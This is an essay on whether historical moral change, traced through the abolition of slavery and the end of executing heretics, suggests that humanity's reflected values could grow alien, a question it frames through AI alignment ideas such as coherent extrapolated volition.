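# Historical moral change as evidence of how alien reflected human values could become

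## What it means to call another age's values alien

Moral change is a shift over time in what a society judges right, wrong or permitted. In 1800 slavery was legal in the southern United States, and most white people there considered it normal. Almost every American now considers it monstrous. Most Americans now also see nothing wrong with marriage between a black person and a white person, a view that would have shocked most white Americans of 1800. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from such marriages, and might have questioned ending slavery if it led to them. He offers this as a thought experiment, without historical evidence, but it illustrates how people who share one of today's moral judgements may strongly reject another.

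Danaher (2021) describes the same pattern in general terms in *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how to study the future of values. Earlier generations held beliefs that now count as bigoted, and they would probably have found some present beliefs abhorrent. The differences grow the further back one looks. Danaher is comparing the received views of each period, which daily belief and practice reflected. Some people always dissented, and he cites a passage of Aristotle's *Politics* as a sign that even in antiquity some people opposed ranking slaves below free men.

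### The inference in steps

Some writers draw a conclusion from this record about values that nobody holds yet. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Human values have moved a long way over recorded history.
2. Reflection did much of the moving: people learned facts, heard arguments and thought them through.
3. More reflection would carry human values further still.
4. So the values that humans would hold after enough reflection might be alien to people alive today, perhaps as alien as the goals of an AI that cared nothing for human concerns.

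Few people dispute step 1, although "a long way" needs a measure. Step 2 is a claim about causes, which Goetz rejects in *Value evolution*, arguing that values change when the change is advantageous. Step 3 is an extrapolation. The forum post *Predicting what future people value* gives the usual reason to expect further change, which is that values have kept shifting throughout history and the present generation has no good reason to think itself an exception. The post also warns of the end-of-history illusion, people's tendency to admit how much they have already changed while expecting to change little in the future.

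Past moral change is a reason to expect more change, whatever the cause. It is weaker evidence that more *reflection* would bring more change. Someone who checks a long sum may make large corrections on the first pass, small ones on the second and none after that. Similarly, people may have made large moral corrections in the past and have little left to correct.

The same history can also be read hopefully. Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks readers to imagine the Romans fixing their own morals in place two thousand years ago, and concludes that a modern society would commit a tragedy by doing the same. He thinks moral progress is real, and on that view, if later values differ from present ones, the difference may well count in their favour. The four steps concern only how far reflected values might lie from present ones, and a large distance could be an improvement,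 a decline or neither.

The question matters to people who work on AI because many of them hope to preserve human values. Danaher complains that they often expect enormous technological change while treating human values as more or less fixed. If step 4 is right, protecting the values humanity would reach on reflection could mean giving up much of what living people care about.

### What reflection would involve

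Reflected values, also called idealised values, are what a person or society would value after learning the relevant facts, hearing the arguments and thinking them through. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. But it is in box B, and he would ask for that box if he knew. In that sense, he wants box B.

A second story about Fred involves a moral decision rather than a mistake about boxes. Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, yet he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had made it. Reflection corrects the decision by drawing on something Fred already believed.

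Reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. People use it loosely, and the course notes *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) distinguish the state from a method of doing philosophy and from a theory of when beliefs are justified. Suppose a woman believes that equal work deserves equal pay, but sees nothing wrong in paying her niece less than her nephew for mowing the same lawn. She cannot comfortably keep both views, so she may raise the niece's pay or decide that the principle does not apply within families. Either way, she keeps comparing her principles and judgements until none of them conflict.

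How far this process might change her views depends on how many principles and arguments she considers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a narrow equilibrium only smooths out irregularities in what a person already thinks. A wide one requires her to weigh every principle she might plausibly adopt, along with the arguments for and against each, and Rawls doubted that anyone could finish. The difference matters a great deal here, because a slaveholder who only made his existing opinions more consistent might well still support slavery.

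Rawls started from certain convictions, including the rejection of racial discrimination and religious intolerance. But he called them "provisional fixed points" and wrote that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift" during reflection. The definition of reflective equilibrium therefore leaves open whether a reflective person will stay near her starting point or leave it.

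Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, acting where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain to a person what her extrapolated self wants. At a short distance, she agrees as soon as somebody explains it. At a medium distance, she needs long education and argument before the answer looks obvious. At a long distance, she finds the answer incomprehensible.

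Yudkowsky uses cheesecake as an example of a long distance between present and reflected values. He supposes that our remote future selves would very probably prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons that no living person could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. So when he made his proposal, he already accepted that some reflected values might make no sense to the people they came from, and he wanted an AI to be slow to act on those values.

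### Verdicts and basic values

A verdict is a judgement that a particular practice is right, wrong or permitted. A basic value is something a person values for its own sake, rather than for what they believe it leads to. Two people can share all their basic values and still reach opposite verdicts.

A magistrate and a probation officer might disagree about short prison sentences for burglary. The magistrate favours them because she thinks they deter burglars. The probation officer opposes them because he thinks prison turns petty thieves into lifelong ones. Both want fewer burglaries and no needless suffering, so a good study of reoffending could change one person's mind without changing what that person cares about. The study would not change the mind of a neighbour who favours prison because he believes burglars deserve to suffer, whatever the effect on crime, since he and the probation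 officer differ in a basic value.

Commenters on *Value evolution* disagreed about what kind of difference separates the present from the past. One argued that people once accepted slavery and cruel punishments because they saw no other way to avoid something worse, much as most people now accept prison because they fear crime. On this view, a visitor from ancient Rome would be surprised but not horrified that a society could function without slaves. Another replied that many people today want criminals punished for the sake of punishment, and would object to a gentler system even if it were shown to cut crime. He expected many Romans to be just as appalled by modern attitudes to slavery and religion. Neither cited evidence from the period. The answer may well vary between practices, and among supporters of the same practice.

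It is also sometimes unclear whether a verdict or a basic value has changed. Danaher notes that people sometimes keep an abstract value, such as justice, but come to think it requires something new, such as progressive taxation. Whether this counts as a new value depends on how abstractly one describes the old one. If the description is abstract enough ("they wanted people to live well"), hardly any basic value has ever changed, and the claim that basic values stayed the same becomes uninteresting.

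It can be similarly hard to tell why a society's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it counts for their own sake, has changed. People who begin to count a group they used to ignore may have learned a fact, such as that its members feel and reason much as they do, or they may have known this all along and only now begun to care. Either change could lead to the same new law, so distinguishing them requires looking at what defenders of the old practice said and did after conceding the facts.

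### Three senses of "alien"

Someone who calls another age's values alien may mean that those values are unfamiliar, that they are abhorrent, or that a world run on them would contain nothing the speaker cares about. Much of the appeal of inferring from past moral change that human values could become alien on reflection comes from switching between these meanings.

Values are unfamiliar when the person judging them does not understand them or cannot see their appeal. Yudkowsky imagines someone from 1800 watching *The Matrix*, who might be confused well before he was offended. Unfamiliarity is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. According to the summary of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, people in the present would find a future that turns out *well* incomprehensible.

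Abhorrent values are ones that the person judging them understands well enough to condemn. The white American of 1800 is disgusted by an interracial marriage because he knows what a marriage is. Yudkowsky is certain that something about the far future would likewise horrify people today, however good that future was, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over it. But while a visitor from 1800 would hate some of what he saw in the America of 2000, he would also recognise a great deal that he loved, including marriages, children, churches, farms, friendships and music.

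A future empty of value is different from one that is merely unfamiliar. The stock example of emptiness is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to have as many as possible. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future which did not reliably inherit human morals in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". He fears a future with nothing in it that a human could be glad of, but he does not require a good future's inhabitants to resemble humans. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith uses "paperclips" in a similarly general sense, to mean a future that somebody has steered hard in a direction that is effectively random from the judge's point of view.

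Only this third sense matches the worry about the paperclip maximiser. A solar system of paperclips would be a catastrophe because love, play, knowledge, beauty and everything else would be gone. This objection does not depend on paperclips being strange, since few objects are more ordinary. Fred, a hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's story, may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still would not want anyone to cover the solar system with paperclips. Nor does the objection depend on moral disgust, since a solar system of paperclips contains no cruelty, breaks no taboo and has nobody left in it to do wrong. Emptiness is also not simply the far end of a scale of horror, because most people would think a world of endless torture worse than a world of paperclips, and their objection to it would be of a different kind.

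A long list of shocking past practices shows that one age can find another's values abhorrent, but it does not establish step 4. The comparison with an AI's goals requires showing that one age's world would be nearly worthless to the other.

That could still happen, because whether a world is empty of value depends on who is judging it. A believer who held that nothing on earth mattered except the true worship of God might see a prosperous secular country as worth no more than a heap of paperclips. We would need evidence to tell how many people in the past had such values and would have kept them on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson and Carlsmith have both asked whether different groups of humans might, in the long run, find each other's values roughly this alien.

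### What to ask of each case

Three questions connect a particular historical change with the inference.

- How far did the verdict move? A practice may go from respectable to criminal, or only from common to slightly embarrassing. Law and opinion may also move at different speeds, and a ban can coexist with wide private approval.
- Did a basic value move with it? If people dropped a practice because they stopped believing in its benefits, their verdict changed and their basic values may have stayed where they were. Such a case lends little support to the idea that reflection leads somewhere alien.
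- What part did argument play? People may have changed their minds because of reasons, or because of wages, wars, laws or the habits of their neighbours. Only the changes that owe something to reasons bear directly on step 2.

Historical change and idealised reflection are different processes. The grandchildren of a conquered people may adopt the conquerors' values because the conquerors run the schools, without hearing a better argument for them. Average opinion can also shift through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger ones take their place, even if nobody changes their mind. Conversely, one person thinking carefully might reach a view that no society has ever adopted.

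A commenter on *Value evolution* made the same point about coherent extrapolated volition. In his view, it starts from people's current values and adjusts them only as those people would wish if they had the time and resources to think, so it doesn't forecast what people will come to value. *Predicting what future people value* likewise lists how values have changed in history and what coherent extrapolated volition, or a deliberate period of "long reflection", would produce as separate questions. A society's later values are therefore weak evidence of what its earlier members would have concluded on reflection, unless the record shows that the values changed for the kind of reasons those members could have accepted.

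## How slavery went from accepted to banned

Slavery is the clearest case of a moral judgement that reversed, and people on both sides wrote down their reasons. Greeks, Romans and Vikings held slaves, traders took captives across the Sahara from the earliest recorded times, and European colonists built plantation economies in the Americas on the labour of enslaved Africans. Today slavery is legal nowhere, though it continues in many places. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in an interview with the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours, describes slavery as the norm for most of history and its abolition in the nineteenth century as very unusual.

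### Aristotle and the people he was answering

The best-known ancient defence of slavery is in Book I of Aristotle's *Politics*, from the fourth century BC. The argument has five main premises.

1. A household needs tools, and some of them have to be living ones. If shuttles could weave by themselves, Aristotle writes, masters would not need slaves. This is a factual claim about technology.
2. In anything made of parts, one part naturally rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body and people rule tame animals, and both are better off for it. This is partly factual, since one could check whether tame animals do better than wild ones. The idea that the superior *ought* to rule is a value.
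3. Some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul. Bodily work is the best they can do, and they can follow another person's reasoning without being able to reason for themselves. This is a factual claim about human beings.
4. People like this benefit from having a master. This is also factual, and together with the value in the second premise it gives Aristotle his conclusion that slavery is right for them.
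5. Such people are found mostly among barbarians, meaning those who are not Greek. This is factual too.

Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature, but he had no dependable way of telling who they were. He saw some of this problem himself. He wrote that nature would like to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that "the opposite often happens". He also recognized that the quality of a soul is harder to see than that of a body, and that good parents do not always have good children.

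Aristotle was also arguing with people who rejected slavery altogether. They held that only law separates a slave from a free man, and that a master's rule is unjust because it interferes with nature. He adds that many jurists attacked the custom that captives in war belong to the victor, because they detested the idea that brute strength could give one man ownership of another. Aristotle partly agrees with them, since the war might have been unjust and the captives might include people of the highest rank, whom nobody would call natural slaves, so by his own standard some of the slaves around him should have been free.

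If all of Aristotle's factual premises are false, there are no natural slaves and his argument justifies nobody's enslavement. But someone who accepted the corrected facts could still believe that the more rational should rule the less rational and may use them as tools. That person could think it right to own someone with a severe intellectual disability. Aristotle's verdict therefore rested mostly on mistakes about people, but also on an underlying belief in natural rank. This leaves open whether anyone could have persuaded him to give up either.

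Most Greeks did not share Aristotle's theory of natural slavery. The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that they considered slavery necessary, which is different from considering it just. In his comparison, people who think judicial punishment is just also think that a properly convicted thief has no real reason to complain, whereas the Greeks took it for granted that a slave had every reason to. In the *Iliad*, Hector's greatest fear about the fall of Troy is that an enemy will lead his wife away into slavery. The orator Alcidamas objected to slavery in general, saying that "nature never made anyone a slave". But few Greeks could imagine how their cities would work without slaves, so they rarely asked whether slavery was just.

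Williams concludes that once someone asks whether slavery is just, it is hard not to see it as unjust, even using only ideas that the Greeks already had. If he is right, modern readers differ from most ancient Greeks more in what they think a good society requires than in what they value. His evidence comes largely from epic, drama and speeches, and he says he is not adding to the history of slavery as an institution. Surviving Greek literature contains very few discussions of whether slavery was just. This is consistent with his reading, but also with a population that did not care much what happened to slaves. Athenian courts accepted a slave's evidence only if it was obtained under torture, and it is hard to see how the city's survival depended on this rule.

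### A sermon that started no movement

About seven centuries after Aristotle, Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now central Turkey, preached on a verse of Ecclesiastes in which the speaker boasts of buying slaves. Andrew Maguire translated the sermon for Early Church Texts. Gregory says that God gave human beings authority over fish, birds and cattle, and that a man who buys people is treating them as livestock. He asks how many obols, a small Greek coin, the buyer paid for the image of God. Since God made every human a ruler of the earth, he argues, a fair price for a person would have to include the earth. He adds that even God would not enslave a free person. The owner has only a written contract to show for his purchase, which moths could eat, and he and his slave breathe the same air, suffer the same illnesses and turn to the same dust.

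In *Mirrors of Death, Images of God* (2024), Breedlove and Fogleman reduce the argument to three premises: humans share one nature, that nature is free, and God put humans in charge only of creatures without reason. The first premise contradicts Aristotle's claim that there are two kinds of people. In *The 'Whole Humanity'* (2009), the theologian David Bentley Hart writes that no other surviving ancient text condemns slavery so fiercely.

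Scholars disagree about what Gregory wanted his listeners to do. Huffmaster (2019) points out that he did not call for abolition or tell them to free their slaves at once, and the historian Susanna Elm has argued that he owned slaves himself. Some readers think he was mainly attacking the vanity of the rich, but Breedlove and Fogleman reply that this underplays what he says about freedom. On any of these readings, a fourth-century Christian congregation heard a complete argument that no human being can own another. One exceptional sermon cannot show that many people agreed with the argument, but it does show that people could think of it long before the eighteenth century.

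In the following centuries, religion increasingly determined who could be enslaved. Christians in western Europe did not enslave other Christians, and Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims, but both continued to enslave outsiders. In the mid-sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas. Brown told 80,000 Hours that antislavery before the eighteenth century usually meant objecting to particular practices in particular places, as Las Casas did, and that hardly anyone proposed to abolish slavery everywhere.

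### From Quaker meetings to Parliament

In 1688 four settlers at Germantown, in Pennsylvania, sent a written protest against slavery to a local meeting of the Quakers, a Protestant group committed to pacifism and plain living. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, and said it applied regardless of skin colour. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it upwards, and the yearly meeting declined to judge it. Many Quakers owned slaves at the time, and some traded in them.

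The Quakers took most of another century to agree with the protest. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown explains why they eventually did. Slavery required violence, produced luxury and encouraged pride, all of which conflicted with what Quakers said they believed. They had no priesthood that could silence a dissenter. In the eighteenth century many of them also worried that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and giving up slaves was a way to show that they still differed from their neighbours. By the 1770s, Quakers who insisted on keeping slaves could no longer be members.

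The results of the Quakers' religious arguments against slavery also depended on how much the local economy relied on it. In most of the northern colonies, slaves made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population, and poor white people did the same kinds of work. Quakers there saw slavery often enough to be troubled by it, but could give it up without ruining themselves. Barbados, a sugar colony that depended entirely on slaves, also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century. Some of them objected to slavery, but others quickly silenced them, and the island never produced a significant group of abolitionists.

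At first the Quakers reformed only themselves. Quakers in London congratulated the Americans on giving up slaves, which required almost no sacrifice from people in England, but then refused to lobby Parliament about the slave trade. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, did the most to carry the argument to outsiders, sending antislavery pamphlets and books all over the colonies and England.

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) explains why a movement against the slave trade appeared in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. Antislavery feeling was common long before anyone organised to act on it, and in Brown's account the American Revolution made slavery a public issue. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he says that people who learned about the slave trade often reacted with horror and then did nothing. He compares them to people today, himself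 included, who think eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway.

The American Revolution made antislavery feelings politically useful. Colonists resisting British taxes began to claim natural rights, which people have before any government grants them. Benezet and other Quakers asked why enslaved Africans did not have them too. British writers asked why anyone should listen to slaveholders talking about liberty, and Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Hardly anyone in this quarrel proposed freeing any slaves. But by blaming each other, both sides treated slavery as something people had chosen, when most had regarded it as how the world worked. Opposing it also became a way to show one's virtue. After losing the war, some Britons wondered what had gone wrong with their empire and were more willing to consider proposals for reforming it.

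In 1787 a small group in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, its most important member, and thinks he partly wanted to make a name for himself. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* describes how, within a few years, petitions were flooding Parliament and people across social and religious divides were boycotting sugar grown by slaves. Then the French Revolution frightened conservatives, and the campaign stalled.

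Both decisive Acts depended on political changes that had little to do with slavery. In 1806 the prime minister, William Pitt, died. The next ministry lasted about a year but included several longstanding opponents of the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Campaigners had expected slavery itself to fade once no new captives arrived. When it did not, they demanded a register of slaves, then milder treatment, then gradual and finally immediate emancipation. In 1832 a reform of the voting system weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament, and the following year Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire.

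The 1833 Act gave slaveholders £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The roughly 800,000 people it freed received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The payment reflects a respect for property that abolition did not change. Many members of the British elite agreed that slavery was horrible but still hesitated to take away other people's property. Few abolitionists believed in racial equality, either. Brown says that nearly everyone on the European side, including opponents of slavery, believed in racial inferiority in some form.

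### Did Britain abolish slavery because it no longer paid?

If slavery ended because it stopped making money, moral argument may have had little to do with ending it. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made the classic case for the economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits in the British West Indies were declining, and that a growing belief in free markets turned the British against the old colonial system.

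Economic historians later tested the claim about profits. In *Econocide* (1977), whose title compares abolition to economic suicide, Seymour Drescher argued that the slave colonies' share of British trade was larger in the years before 1807 than before the American war. Britain had also recently captured new land well suited to sugar. According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved the claim of declining profits, but Williams's argument about free-market ideas has lasted better. Brown says he knows of no slaveholders anywhere in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

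*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, estimates that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 British people died in the effort. The financial estimate includes lost business as well as the navy's long campaign against other countries' slave ships. A country following only its economic interest would not have pursued this policy.

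These figures are for Britain as a whole, but Britons did not all have the same stake in the decision. The planters who lost most had fought abolition, and most of the hundreds of thousands who signed petitions gave up very little by signing. Members of Parliament in 1807 could not have foreseen sixty years of costs. Brown also allows that some interests favoured abolition, including strategic ones in 1807 and middle-class voters' resentment of rich slaveholders. He thinks historians still have to explain why abolition and the Industrial Revolution happened in the same country at about the same time. The evidence therefore rules out the simple theory that slavery was already ending because it was unprofitable, but it leaves plenty of room for causes other than moral argument, such as religious rivalry, national pride and luck in Parliament.

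### Could slavery have lasted?

A moral change is contingent if it could easily not have happened, or could have gone another way. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent and that slavery might have persisted. He relies heavily on Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment after the American Revolution was, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. One activist he admires is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados and spent years staging disruptive protests against Quaker slaveholders.

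Brown argues that the abolitionist movement was contingent because it had no precedent and almost nobody imagined it before it existed. People had believed in natural rights for centuries without concluding that they should free African slaves. He is much less inclined to call the later stages contingent, since once a lobby was trying again every year, it became far more likely to win in Parliament eventually.

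Many readers of MacAskill's book objected that slavery could not have survived industrialisation. Brown answers that owners have used slaves for much more than field labour. Slaves have been domestic servants, soldiers and officials, and sexual exploitation has been among the main reasons for holding them. A richer, more mechanised society might still have found uses for people it could legally own, though Brown admits that nobody can test this.

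Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, argues that MacAskill credits moral campaigners with what revolution, war and payments to slaveholders achieved. MacAskill's book praises Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the formerly enslaved army in Haiti, and Schliesser cannot recall it mentioning the American Civil War. He also accuses MacAskill of exaggerating how universal slavery was, since many cultures did without it. MacAskill's explanation, which Schliesser quotes, is that resistance by slaves is easy to understand and occurred throughout history, so the puzzle is why people who benefited from slavery turned against it.

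That approach explains the end of slavery poorly, though it is a reasonable way to choose a puzzle. Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, was probably the most profitable slave colony in the world. In 1791 its enslaved people rose against their owners and freed themselves by force. In 1794 the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies, though Napoleon restored it in most of them eight years later. These events are hard to reconcile with Brown's statement that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power. Tens of thousands of slaves also revolted in Jamaica, a British colony, at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament passed the emancipation Act.

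The revolts also complicate the idea that "human values" changed. Brown supposes that the enslaved, if polled, would have condemned their treatment in one set of terms or another. Their opinion of their own enslavement did not need to change for slavery to end. But people can condemn their own enslavement without condemning slavery itself. Brown describes West African princes from slave-trading families whom other traders captured and shipped to the Americas. When they were eventually sent home, they went straight back to selling people.

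The role of chance in abolition weakens the argument from past moral change to alien reflected values less than it first appears to. Brown claims that an organised *movement* against slavery was unlikely, but he thinks slavery's wrongness was fairly easy to see. Luck may have decided whether Britain acted in 1807, even though almost anyone who thought about slavery with an open mind would have judged it wrong.

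### Reasoning towards slavery

The American South is the main evidence against this comfortable view. In the decades after independence, many Southern leaders called slavery a necessary evil, much as Williams thinks most Greeks did. By the 1830s, under attack from abolitionists, a new generation called it good. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". He argued that in every wealthy and civilised society, one group had lived on the labour of another. He said the South at least looked after its workers when they were old or sick, while Europe left its poor to the workhouse. He also claimed that Africans had improved under slavery.

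George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, defended slavery in *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857). He argued that a factory owner takes what he can from his workers and owes them nothing once they are too ill to work, while a master has to feed his slaves for life. He saw free competition as a war in which the strong ruined the weak, and he believed most people needed a master to protect them. He was prepared to apply this to white workers too, and he rejected the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal.

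Fitzhugh's position was more consistent than that of the American revolutionaries. Abolitionists had pointed out that slavery contradicts natural rights, and they expected people to give up slavery, but Fitzhugh rejected natural rights instead. Calls for consistency could push people in either direction, depending on which belief they were more willing to give up. Fitzhugh is a real example of the slaveholder who makes his opinions consistent and still supports slavery.

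Calhoun and Fitzhugh were not reasoning under good conditions. Their society's wealth depended on slavery, and both men relied on false beliefs about black people. From 1835 Southern mobs and postmasters kept abolitionist pamphlets out of the mail, and most Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Slaves knew most about whether slavery was good for them, but they had almost no part in the discussion. The two men are therefore poor evidence of what slaveholders would have concluded after learning the facts and hearing every argument, but good evidence that intelligence, education and a great deal of argument can lead people away from the view, now held by almost everybody, that slavery is wrong.

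### How far the verdict moved, and why

Owning people was once legal in much of the world. It is now legal nowhere, and no country has a serious movement to restore it. Judgments about closely related practices changed more slowly. In the late nineteenth century, European governments cited the suppression of slavery as a reason to colonise Africa, then tolerated forced labour there that Brown calls almost indistinguishable from slavery.

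Whether rejecting slavery required a change in basic values depends on the defender. Greeks who thought slavery was a terrible but unavoidable misfortune could have changed their verdict by learning that a city can prosper without it. Aristotle and Fitzhugh also believed in natural rank, and would have had to give that up or at least stop acting on it. Many Europeans knew what happened on slave ships and disliked it, but went on buying sugar. They did not think suffering was good, but they cared too little about those particular people to stop, so they had to change how much weight they gave to strangers. The slaveholders' values were not alien in the sense of leaving nothing worth caring about. Most of what they wanted for themselves and their families, including freedom, is what people want now, and they are abhorrent because they took it from the people they enslaved.

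Argument helped end slavery, but it was not enough on its own. Gregory's reasons were available for some fourteen centuries before a movement used similar ones, and natural rights were a familiar idea long before 1776. Argument succeeded most clearly among the Quakers, who compared slavery with principles they already held and decided to give it up, though even they did so where it cost them fairly little. Beyond the Quakers, ending slavery took a quarrel over taxes, a lost war, changes of government, a large payment to slaveholders and armed revolt by slaves. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has based a theory of moral learning largely on this case. She argues that organised resistance teaches people things that argument alone does not.

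## How killing heretics gave way to religious freedom

It is natural to distrust slaveholders' defences of slavery because they profited from it, but the classic defences of religious persecution came from theologians who said they were acting out of love. Most of their reasoning is easy to follow. To the Catholic Church, a heretic is someone who has accepted the Christian faith and then stubbornly rejects part of its teaching. Medieval authorities burned heretics at Orléans in 1022, and Spain hanged a schoolteacher, Cayetano Ripoll, for heresy as late as 1826. Almost everyone in Europe today would call such a killing murder.

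### Augustine changes his mind about force

Augustine was bishop of Hippo, in what is now Algeria. His main local opponents were the Donatists, Christians who had broken with the Catholic Church after accusing some of its clergy of surrendering sacred books to Roman persecutors. The emperors passed laws to fine and exile Donatists, and Augustine defended these laws in *Letter 93*, written in 408 to a bishop from a small Donatist splinter group. He argued that if a man delirious with fever was about to destroy himself, his friend would tie him up, and the man would be grateful once he recovered. He also cited a parable in Luke's gospel in which a host tells his servant to "compel them to come in" to a banquet.

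Augustine thought fear could produce belief only indirectly. He says some Donatists already agreed with the Catholics but were afraid of their neighbours, while others stayed out of habit or had never bothered to examine the question. In his view, a fine gave all of them a reason to think again. He wanted teaching to go with the penalties, because frightening people without instructing them would look like tyranny.

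Augustine had once believed that Christians should rely on argument alone, since force would only fill the Church with people pretending to be Catholics. His colleagues changed his mind with examples, starting with his home town, which had given up Donatism out of fear of the imperial laws and now detested it. He revised a moral view in light of evidence, as reflection is supposed to involve, but the evidence was poor. People who have just converted to escape a fine have every reason to say they are grateful, even if they are only pretending to believe. Augustine asked officials not to execute Donatists, but he took it for granted that all Christians approved of the death penalty for pagan sacrifice.

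### Aquinas's argument for execution

Thomas Aquinas, the most influential theologian of the medieval Church, defended killing heretics in his *Summa Theologiae*, written between about 1265 and 1274. New Advent's *Question 11. Heresy* translates his argument as follows.

1. Faith gives life to the soul, while money only supports the life of the body.
2. So corrupting the faith is a graver crime than forging money.
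3. Rulers justly put forgers to death.
4. So heretics deserve death even more than forgers do.
5. The Church is merciful and hopes to win the heretic back, so it warns him twice before acting.
6. If he still refuses, the Church gives up hope of converting him and considers the salvation of everyone else. Heresy spreads. Arius, a fourth-century priest who denied that Christ was fully God, was a single spark in Alexandria, and because nobody put it out at once, the fire spread across the world.
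7. So the Church should expel the heretic and hand him to a secular court for execution.

The first four steps concern what the heretic deserves, and the rest concern protecting other people. Someone who thinks forgers belong in prison can agree that heresy is worse than forgery and still reject the fourth step.

Aquinas then considers heretics who repent, return to heresy and repent again. He says the Church should forgive them but not save them from execution. To him, charity means wanting spiritual good for people first, and wanting life, property and reputation for them only as far as these serve their own salvation or that of others. If one man's survival puts many souls at risk, people should, out of charity, prefer that he not survive.

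Aquinas knew the arguments against killing heretics. One objection he answers is based on Jesus's parable of the weeds, in which a farmer lets weeds grow among the wheat until harvest. Another, translated by Dyson (2012) in *Religion and politics*, quotes the early bishop John Chrysostom as saying that it is not right to kill heretics. Aquinas replied that the parable applies only where pulling up the weeds would uproot the wheat as well. He also did not think Christians should force everyone to believe. In a passage quoted in *Filippino Lippi, Triumph of St Thomas Aquinas over the Heretics (1489-91)* (2014), a blog post about a painting, he says that Christians who conquer unbelievers should leave them free to believe or not. He thought heretics were different because they had once professed the faith, and others could force them to keep their promise.

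### The same concern with different facts

Suppose a magistrate cares only about how well people's lives go, before and after death. Joan, a weaver in his town, denies a central Christian doctrine and has ignored two warnings. The magistrate believes that she is already damned, and that if she lives, she will persuade ten neighbours, who will then suffer in hell forever. By his reasoning, executing her would shorten one life but save ten people from hell. If nothing milder would stop her, he would have her killed out of concern for people.

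Now suppose he stops believing that God damns anyone for a mistaken opinion. Joan will still persuade ten neighbours, but he no longer thinks this will harm them. Executing her would take one life and save nobody, so the same concern for people now leads him to let her live.

The magistrate would reach the same verdict if he still believed in hell but learned that nobody listens to Joan. Killing her would then protect no one, and it would end any chance of her repenting. In both versions he cares about other people as much as he did at the start.

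The case for execution also depends on the factual beliefs that the Church is right about the doctrine, that Joan's death won't make her a martyr who wins twenty converts, and that banishing her wouldn't work just as well. A person could give up any of these beliefs and come to oppose the execution without caring more about Joan.

This explains only the part of Aquinas's argument about protecting others. He also held that heretics deserve death, so a judge who agreed with him would still have a reason to punish Joan after learning she was harmless.

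### Worship as an end in itself

The example also leaves out God. When Aquinas explains why the Church may limit its forgiveness, he mentions God's honour alongside the good of one's neighbour. He says people may forgive offences against themselves but have no right to forgive offences against God. Augustine quotes converts who thanked God for teaching them that it is fitting to worship him "in unity". Both men thought that worship benefits the worshipper, but also that people owe it to God.

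Suppose the magistrate learns that Joan's heresy harms nobody, in this life or the next. If he cares only about people's welfare, he no longer has a reason to object to it. But he may also value true worship for its own sake, in which case he will still think something bad happens whenever Joan's followers pray. He may no longer think it bad enough to kill for, but he would think a town without true worship lacked something of the highest importance.

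A modern secular government, by contrast, may protect churches because its citizens want them, much as it protects football clubs, but it would see no loss if everyone happily stopped attending. A society that takes this view has changed its beliefs about hell and the spread of heresy, and has also lost a basic value that medieval Europe held.

A change in factual belief also explains this shift among atheists, who think there is no God to worship. But many people in tolerant countries believe in God, and few of them want the state to treat a neighbour's false worship as a wrong against God. They may still value worship for its own sake in their own lives, but they no longer expect their society to pursue it. Duties to ancestors have faded in a similar way.

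The loss of worship is the change in this history that comes closest to leaving one age's world without value by the standards of another. Read literally, Aquinas's account of charity implies that a healthy, peaceful and godless country would contain almost nothing that a charitable person would have reason to want for its people. But Aquinas also wrote at length about justice, friendship and good government, and he would have seen such a country, unlike a heap of paperclips, as full of souls to convert.

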